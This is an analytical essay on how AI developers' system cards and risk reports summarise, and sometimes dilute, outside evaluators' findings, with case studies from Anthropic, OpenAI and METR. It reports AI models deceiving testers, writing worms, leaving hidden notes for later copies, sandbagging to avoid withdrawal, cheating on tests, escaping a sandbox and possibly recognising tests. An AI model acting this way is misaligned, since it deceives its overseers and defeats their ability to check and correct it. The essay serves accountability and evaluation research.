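# How model documentation should report disagreement between AI developers and external evaluators

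## System cards, outside testers and the kinds of disagreement between them

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. Much of a card consists of test results, such as how well the model writes code or how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, argues that public trust depends on knowing what such tests measure, how the company ran them and how the results shaped its decisions. The developer writes the card but can include evidence from others. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company publishes summaries of outside organisations' tests in its cards.

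A risk report goes further than a system card. In it, a developer argues, with evidence, how much risk its models pose and reaches an overall judgement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a pilot report covering the models it had deployed as of summer 2025. The company concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. It published two reviews with the report, one internal and one by an outside organisation. These reports have since grown, and the one Anthropic published in August 2026 ran to 186 pages and gave a risk level for each of four threat models (accounts of how serious harm could come about), according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

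Both kinds of document use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the developer sets in advance as triggers for stronger safeguards or a new assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes the usual procedure in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The company first tests whether a model crosses a threshold, for example by substantially helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons. If it does, the company must add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. If the company finds that the model falls just short, it avoids a good deal of work.

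These documents have a mixed readership. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among the people who need reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist. Few of them can check a technical argument themselves. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, begins by noting that many policymakers are unclear about how AI evaluations work. Such readers will naturally look for a statement of whether the outside testers agreed with the developer.

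### The outsiders

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety argument, and there are not many of them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how much AI systems can do without human help, including in AI research. According to TIME, its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing such tests. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risk, and OpenAI has used its Virology Capabilities Test.

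The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a center in the US Commerce Department do similar work. The US center, until recently called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI's agreements with developers let it test models before public release, according to NIST, the federal standards agency. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with safeguards reduced or removed, ExecutiveGov reported. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits governments with expertise that private testers may lack, such as in intelligence analysis.

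However, a government tester does not always inform the public. The US institute has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

Since September 2026, some outsiders have also served as embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer for weeks or months with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can observe a model during training and speak directly to staff. A team from METR began work on similar terms in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

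### Testing a model and reviewing an argument

Evaluators do two different jobs, and METR lists its reports on them separately.

One job of outside evaluators is to test the model with their own methods. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model. They tested abilities including working alone for long periods, planning laboratory experiments and carrying out cyberattacks. Groups working on biology and hacking received versions with and without safety measures, so they could see what the model could do when unrestricted. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which may show signs of deception that don't appear in the final answer. This job produces a result, such as a success rate or an observed behaviour.

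The other job is to review the developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between re-running the company's tests, checking whether the tests measure what they should, and assessing the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. A reviewer of the whole argument looks for errors in reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it towards harmful uses to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results instead. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

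An evaluator's job limits what it can dispute. A tester who never saw the company's safety argument can contradict a number in it but cannot judge whether the argument is coherent. Someone who reviews the argument without using the model can fault the reasoning but will miss errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Readers of a system card therefore need to know which job an outside organisation did when it "assessed" a model.

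### Five kinds of disagreement

A developer takes several steps between running a test and releasing a model, and an evaluator may disagree with the developer at any step. Invented examples help distinguish these disagreements.

A disagreement over *measurement* concerns what the model can do or how it behaves. A developer might report that its model completes 20 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, while an evaluator who runs the same exercises gets 35 per cent. The results may differ because models sometimes react strongly to small changes in the wording of a task, or because the two teams score the same answer differently. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the field has no technical standards for these tests, which makes results hard to compare. Readers need to know how each team got its number before concluding that either made a mistake.

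A disagreement over *evidence* concerns whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and it can arise even when both sides accept the same results. Suppose a developer concludes that its model could not help anyone grow a dangerous virus because the model failed a written biology exam. The evaluator accepts the score but thinks that a written exam shows little about whether the model could help in a laboratory. The evaluator need not believe that the model is dangerous to object that the developer has not shown otherwise.

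Developers and evaluators can also disagree about whether a model has reached a *threshold*, a level of ability that the developer set in advance. The developer might place its model below the level at which its own policy requires tighter security, while the evaluator looks at the same results and thinks the model has probably passed it. The wording of a threshold can allow this. For example, two careful people can disagree about whether the same results show that a model "substantially" assists a weapons programme.

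Developers and evaluators can also disagree about the *decision*, meaning what to do given the risk. For example, both might agree that a determined user could defeat a model's safeguards in a day, but the developer releases it anyway while the evaluator would have waited for a repair. They may also disagree about whether to continue training a model, or whether the company's own staff should be using it yet. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want to test models while they are still in training.

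Finally, the evaluator may reach *no conclusion*. For instance, a developer judges the risk to be low, but an evaluator that had four days with the model and could not see its reasoning reports that it cannot tell. More time and access would resolve that case, but not every case. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. UK AISI likewise considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe. "We cannot tell" may be the most accurate finding available, and it is neither agreement nor disagreement. It is also the easiest finding to lose, because readers cannot distinguish a card that omits it from one whose evaluator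 had no objection.

These five kinds of disagreement have to be kept separate because agreement at one step implies very little about the others. For example, a developer might report a very low risk of its model helping to make a weapon. The evaluator measured a higher success rate than the developer did, thinks the test was poor, and believes the model has crossed the threshold. It still considers the risk very low, because the weapon also requires equipment that hardly anyone can buy. The developer can truthfully write that the evaluator agreed with its conclusion, even though the evaluator disputes almost everything the developer offered in support of it.

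An evaluator can agree with a developer's conclusion but not with the argument for it. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report but found the evidence in it inadequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that risk was low but thought it plausible that models had crossed an early warning threshold. If an evaluator agrees for its own reasons, its agreement holds only as long as those reasons do. Suppose it agrees that a model poses little risk only because the equipment needed to cause harm is scarce. The developer may well use the same kind of argument for its next model, by which time the equipment may be cheap, and a reader told only that "the evaluator agreed" would not know that the argument was weak from the start.

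### Which disagreements are material

Two teams of specialists who examine the same model will differ on dozens of points, and a system card that listed them all would be of little use. The card should report only the material disagreements, meaning those that could change a reader's view of the risk or of the decision taken.

A small gap between the developer's result and the evaluator's can matter more than a large one. Suppose a company must add stronger safeguards once its model reaches 50 per cent on a test. If the developer measures 10 per cent and the evaluator 25, both results are well below the threshold. If they measure 48 and 52, the safeguards depend on which result is accepted. Outside assessors already apply a similar principle. According to the Frontier Model Forum, those who re-run a company's tests tend to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or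 close to a threshold. The gap between 10 and 25 could still matter if it shows that the developer's method understates what its models can do, because that would call every other score in the system card into question.

Evaluators appear to be applying a test of this sort to their own work. Anthropic was due to revise the public version of its February report after the review, and METR committed to publishing a further review if the new text contained changes that "materially affect our opinions". Under a similar rule for its later review of the August report, METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on information Anthropic had redacted from the public version. In both cases the evaluator decided what mattered. That seems right, since a developer has an obvious interest in finding a disagreement minor, though an evaluator may also overrate its own objections.

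### What the reader cannot see

The developer usually chooses the evaluator, grants the access and publishes the document. METR lists fifteen reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of which it carried out in partnership with a developer. The three without company involvement all covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. An outsider has to wait for an invitation to evaluate a model that a company keeps on its own computers, especially one it has not yet released.

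Money complicates the relationship between developers and outside evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, and some decline. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does use access and free computing credits that companies provide. Even an evaluator that takes no payment depends on the developer to grant it access for future evaluations.

Developers also have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic notes that some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and Brundage and colleagues, who are critical of current practice, accept that many details are legitimately confidential. But the more evidence a company withholds, the more the public has to rely on the evaluator's opinion. METR could freely share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic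 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can then do little except trust the wording of the opinion, so it matters who controls that wording. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts that let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, on terms the public rarely sees. They add that the public can seldom tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

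When a system card names an outside evaluator but records no disagreement, there are several possible explanations. The evaluator may have agreed with everything, or only with the overall conclusion. The developer may never have asked for the evaluator's view of that conclusion, or the evaluator may have had too little access to form one. The evaluator may also have objected in a passage that was cut before publication. In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter that asks companies to allow and encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from those of company employees. On the same day, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

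## Outside test results printed in the developer's own system card

Some system cards quote an outside tester at length. Readers can then compare the tester's words with the developer's summary, often in the same document, and see which reservations the developer kept. The fullest examples come from Anthropic, and in the earliest of these the tester advised against release.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

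Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to catch problems that its own tests might miss. Apollo tested whether an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training, would deceive or sabotage the people it worked for. In most of the tests, a system prompt (standing instructions the model reads first) told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". The settings were artificial, with company names such as "SocialMedia Co."

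Apollo found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any leading model it had studied before. The snapshot tried to write self-spreading worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. When Apollo asked the snapshot about its actions, it sometimes kept lying. It could also underperform on purpose if it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. Apollo thought that the attempts would probably have failed in practice, and it did not believe that the snapshot could cause a catastrophe while scheming. But the snapshot deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

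In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Apollo's summary fills most of page 30, and the advice comes at the end of its last bullet point, on page 31. Anthropic's reply follows directly. The company agreed that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in the snapshot. It attributed most of the behaviour, though not all, to a fault it had not yet fixed: the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily. Staff had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of the training. They restored it and made several rounds of other changes, after which Anthropic believed it had largely solved the problem. It also criticised the tests because none of them used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Even so, it called the increase in deception since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

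The card reports no retest by Apollo, and Anthropic wrote that it had no results from the same evaluations on the final model. It believed the final model would behave roughly like other models already in use, partly because of similar scenarios in its own automated audit. That is relevant evidence, but it comes from different tests, run by the developer. Repeating Apollo's existing tests would have shown much more directly whether the repair had worked. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive that advice and not hire it again for the final model. The same commenter liked the card overall and thought other companies, which admitted less, were far worse.

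Anthropic released a later version of the model than the one Apollo had advised against releasing. Apollo had not tested the later version, so the warning and the release decision in the card are about different versions. The card links them through Anthropic's belief that the later version was better.

The advice is also hard to find. The card has more than 120 pages, and neither its abstract nor its account of the release decision mentions Apollo's view, though that account does cite several outside testers who told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic may have left out Apollo's view because a warning that the model deceived people did not fit neatly into the categories it used to make the decision. Its policy required tests on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities, and the decision depended on which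 level of safeguards those results called for.

In the card's section on deception, Anthropic wrote that none of its own assessments had "given cause for concern about systematic deception or hidden goals". Five pages later, the card reports Apollo's finding of record levels of strategic deception. Both statements can be true, because Apollo usually gave the model its goal and so was not looking for a hidden one, but the card does not explain this.

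Anthropic quoted Apollo's advice in full and put its answer next to it. Fortune (2025) reported the advice two days after the release. Fortune would have had nothing to report if Anthropic had written only that Apollo "assessed an early snapshot for sabotage".

### A result that does not fit in one number

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on an estimate of the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

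But the model cheated. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids, and it detected a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

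| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots.

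None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it never showed. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. A developer who printed only the 11.3-hour figure would be quoting the result of METR's standard method correctly but would still mislead readers.

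METR's main measurement had failed, but it still reached a conclusion. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Writing only that METR judged the model to be below the threshold would be accurate, but most readers would assume that METR's own measurements had shown this.

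A short summary could also reverse METR's view of the misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It credited OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing incidents and not training the model to hide its reasoning. But METR said it might worry more if future models appeared better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. In METR's view, an ordinary test before release cannot rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. A card that reported only the reassurance would mislead readers about what it would mean if a later model showed less misbehaviour.

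METR published all this on its own website after OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the post. The post includes no reply from OpenAI.

### What "consistent with" leaves out

Anthropic's system cards from the summer of 2026 contain long passages by METR, which each card's executive summary reduces to one sentence. That sentence hardly changed between June and September.

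In June, METR (2026) published a short account of its tests on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described as its most capable model yet. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper bound on its abilities. A safety argument needs an upper bound to show that the model's abilities are too limited to be dangerous. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound with these tests and would need to build more hard tasks. It thought the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

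Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, reprints these passages on pages 50 and 51 with all of METR's hedges. But the card has more than 300 pages and sorts outside findings by topic, so UK AISI's results alone appear under four headings. Many readers will therefore rely on the executive summary, which describes the model as "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and on the expected trend. The summary adds that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion".

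Anthropic described METR's results as "consistent with" its whole determination that the model fell short of the threshold for automated AI research. This is true but weak, because it means only that the results did not contradict the determination. METR's test could not set an upper bound on the model's capability, so its results would also have been consistent with a considerably stronger model. METR had used the phrase for a narrower claim, that its results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

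In that determination, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR's tests bear on the first finding but provide little evidence about the second, because an outsider who uses a model over the internet cannot see how fast the company's own research is moving. The on-trend result offers some indirect support for the second finding, since a sudden acceleration would probably produce a model above the trend. But METR relied partly on "a small amount of additional evidence" from Anthropic for that result, so the confirmation was not fully independent.

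The missing upper bound mattered more because Anthropic's own tests had also become too easy to settle the question. Mythos 5 had passed the top human-level mark on all but one of the company's automated research tasks, and Anthropic wrote that these tasks no longer gave evidence that the model was below the threshold. It relied mainly on its employees' experience of working with the model. A reader of the executive summary would not learn that the inside and outside tests shared this problem. The problem has continued. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of their METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

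Lack of space doesn't explain the omission. The executive summary's sentence about METR has thirteen words. By adding about ten words, Anthropic could have written that METR "could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities but thought it probably unable to automate multi-week research projects". The company also treats mismatches between the summary and the body as errors, at least sometimes. On 25 June it changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section and recorded the correction at the front of the card, but it left the sentence about METR unchanged.

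### A finding above the trend

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a summary of METR's evaluation. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for ten business days and tested it on three sets of tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

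Mythos 5.1 did particularly well on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR found it markedly better on this task than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and described the result as consistent with an "above-trend increase in specific capabilities relevant for AI R&D". The model remained below expert level on the two tasks that called for more judgement, open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR suspected that real AI research depends heavily on such judgement, so it thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not fully automate research or drastically speed it up.

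Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 includes all of this on pages 40 to 42, but its executive summary leaves out the above-trend result. The summary describes the model's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends" and adds that METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

That sentence can reasonably be defended, because the result came from a single task, METR thought it plausible that the model's training had targeted similar tasks, and METR's overall judgement was close to Anthropic's. But the summary claims that the model is on trend, and readers weighing that claim most need the one METR finding that suggested otherwise. Anthropic doesn't respond to the finding in the conclusion after METR's text either, so readers can't tell whether the company thought the result was an artefact of training or too narrow to matter.

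The summary also leaves out some of Anthropic's own doubts. In the body of the card, Anthropic says it had expressed less confidence in its August risk report than in earlier reports, partly because of "early signs of potential acceleration". The summary keeps the "low" rating but omits this loss of confidence. That makes it less likely that Anthropic was singling out METR's reservations, since shortening a text tends to remove hedges regardless of who wrote them.

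In the same summary, however, Anthropic reported an incident observed by another outside tester, which it did not name there. During testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and included it "for transparency". This example shows that an executive summary can include both a specific outside finding and the developer's view of it.

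On another point, METR's view was less worrying than Anthropic's. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff had estimated that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. METR suspected that this estimate was too high, though it had not set out to check the survey. Anthropic printed METR's doubt without replying to it. A report that covered only cases where outsiders were more worried than the developer would omit this disagreement.

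### The Opus 5.5 summary

Three weeks later, the executive summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 was even shorter: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." It does not name the tester. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), lists the organisations METR and Frontier Design among those who tested the model before release.

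Anthropic determined that Opus 5.5 remained far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. METR (2026) had asked questions closer to this determination than its June tests were. It tried to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR called the work preliminary, and its testing covered five tasks over ten business days.

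METR also set two limits on its findings. It did not intend to verify that Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold in its policies, and it did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably behaves as its developer intends. Neither limit appears in the executive summary. The first matters because the sentence about external testing is in a paragraph about Anthropic's policy thresholds, where "consistent with this determination" sounds like a second opinion on whether the model had crossed one. The second matters more for the launch announcement, where the sentence naming the testers comes directly before a claim that Opus 5.5 was the best-performing model yet on Anthropic's own alignment audit. A hurried reader could easily suppose that METR had endorsed that claim too.

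METR says it approved the final text of its own summary, but this does not show that it approved how Anthropic describes that summary elsewhere in the card.

A card can also include an outside view that is out of date. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 that contains observations from 23 September. METR thought the model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. By November, METR had finished a separate assessment of Anthropic based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view. Without the date and that reference, readers of the card would have assumed the September observations were METR's current opinion.

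### Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

These comparisons require the tester's own words, and METR's list of model evaluations includes no report on a model from Google, Meta or xAI, though xAI has given METR access and computing credits. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the Mythos summaries, and other outsiders may have tested these companies' models. But a reader who finds a sentence about "external testing" in one of these companies' cards cannot use the list to check it.

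When Anthropic released Opus 4 with a full system card in May 2025, Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing model cards. If a card comes out weeks after the model, readers learn of a tester's reservations only when people are already using the model, unless the tester publishes separately.

METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without working with their developers, so it had complete control over the wording of its reports, and no developer can reduce its findings to a phrase in an executive summary that METR never saw. But such findings come too late to appear in the documents released with a model or to affect the decision to release it. In these cases, METR also has no access to the kind of internal information it relied on for the Mythos models.

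### How the cases compare

| Model | Where the outside finding appears | Who wrote the wording | Hedges kept or lost | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Pages 30–31 of the card; not in the abstract or the account of the release decision | Apollo, in a long quotation | Kept, including the advice against deployment | Detailed: accepted most of the findings, criticised the tests, described repairs; no results from the same tests on the final model |
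| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR's website | METR, after review by OpenAI | Kept: three estimates, none of them robust | None in METR's post |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Pages 50–51 of the card; one sentence in the executive summary | METR in the body; Anthropic in the summary | Kept in the body; the summary omits the missing upper bound and the call for more time and information | "Consistent with" Anthropic's own determination |
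| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Pages 40–42 of the card; one sentence in the executive summary | METR in the body, with edits open to Anthropic; Anthropic in the summary | Kept in the body; the summary omits the above-trend result | "Consistent with" Anthropic's assessment; no answer on the above-trend result |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR's text in the card; one sentence in the executive summary, without METR's name | METR in its own text, with edits open to Anthropic; Anthropic in the summary | Kept in METR's text; the summary omits that METR did not set out to verify a threshold | "Consistent with" Anthropic's determination |

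## Outside reviews that accept a risk report's conclusion but fault its evidence

METR has also reviewed the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports, in four rounds between October 2025 and October 2026, and agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. In 2025 it thought Anthropic's evidence supported that conclusion, but by May 2026 it thought the evidence in a later report did not.

### Motives that a model need not write down

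Anthropic's pilot report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It described nine routes to catastrophe, including poisoning the training data of later models and escaping from the company's computers. It gave three general reasons why Opus 4 was unlikely to get far along any of them. The model was unreliable at complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

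METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk and all nine routes. It also agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed about the model's hidden reasoning and goals.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about whether a model has to think in words to deceive. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to be able to hide a bad motive everywhere, because it would have to work out how to do so without writing down any of its reasoning. METR thought this might be true of complicated schemes but not of simple ones. A model could learn during training to keep quiet about a motive, much as people avoid an awkward subject without first deciding to. It could also learn to recognise a test and behave well without writing anything about it, in which case Anthropic's reassuring test results would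 be weaker evidence.

Anthropic had penalised Opus 4 when it caught the model reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Such a penalty can teach a model to cheat less visibly instead of stopping. This worried METR, so it asked whether training had put any pressure on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

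METR still considered a serious hidden problem unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. The disagreement "slightly reduced" its confidence in the conclusion. One of its smaller criticisms was that Anthropic had treated the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 (talking it out of its rules) as a sign of limited ability, though METR thought the two were almost unrelated. A more serious complaint was that Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. METR noted that existing models might conceivably manage it if a company took no precautions.

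When Anthropic published METR's review, it said it did not endorse every concern raised. Readers could not tell from this which concerns Anthropic rejected, or why. METR had marked only three issues as significant, so Anthropic could have answered each in a short paragraph.

### Tests that a model can recognise

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, the tests Anthropic uses to look for misbehaviour. METR doubted that these tests were sensitive enough to catch misbehaviour if it existed. One reason was that a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

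An invented example shows how much sensitivity matters. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a serious hidden fault, and it then passes a test that never raises false alarms. The chance that it has the fault falls to about half a per cent if the test catches 95 per cent of such faults, but only to about 5 per cent if the test catches half of them. The developer sees the same result in both cases, so it needs another way to find out how sensitive the test is.

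METR knew of misaligned behaviours in Opus 4.6 that the assessment had not caught. They were not severe, but they gave METR the impression that similar ones might still be undiscovered.

METR also said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This record is useful evidence because a model that behaves well only in tests has many chances to misbehave in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about sabotage inside Anthropic, which a competent saboteur would try to hide. A company also doesn't have this evidence when it is deciding whether to release a model.

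### The survey of sixteen employees

METR relied even more heavily on later evidence in its May 2026 review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. The section covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development in AI or any other field. Anthropic concluded that the risk of this leading to a catastrophe was very low.

Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 4.6's ability to work alone had mostly become too easy to show whether it could automate AI research, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. From the survey, Anthropic concluded that the model could not, because it was not close to replacing even an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it also considered the risk from automated research in general to be low for the time being.

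METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey's most important question, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 40 per cent chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw no chance, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low, however many people answered it. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

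Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up only with these five, whose answers implied a higher risk, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, but called this a minor issue because the summaries it saw gave no reason to suspect strong pressure. Even without pressure, following up with only one side biases the result, because an employee who had underrated the model by mistake would not have had the same chance to reconsider.

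One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it counted the missing answer as a "no". The risk report then stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR thought this was inaccurate and suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50 per cent. One answer hardly changes the risk estimate, but "none" makes the participants seem unanimous, when nearly a third had initially answered otherwise.

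The wording of the survey may also have encouraged low answers. The title named ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and the opening lines described employees' answers as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both this framing and the small sample minor issues. It was more worried about whether employees could answer accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of employees' guesses about how much a model they had hardly used could improve with better tools.

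Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic asked whether the model could fully automate AI research, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without doing all of it, for example by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably true but lacked the expertise to check.

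METR rated Anthropic's main claims separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. But it was "uncertain" whether the model's inability to automate research was enough to show that the risk was low.

METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which made METR less worried, but METR still needed the evidence from outside the company.

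Much of that outside evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. METR's agreement in May therefore shows that the risk turned out to be very low, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good grounds for saying so in February. Policymakers can rely on METR's conclusion to judge whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous, but METR's criticism is more useful for judging whether Anthropic's methods would catch a dangerous model.

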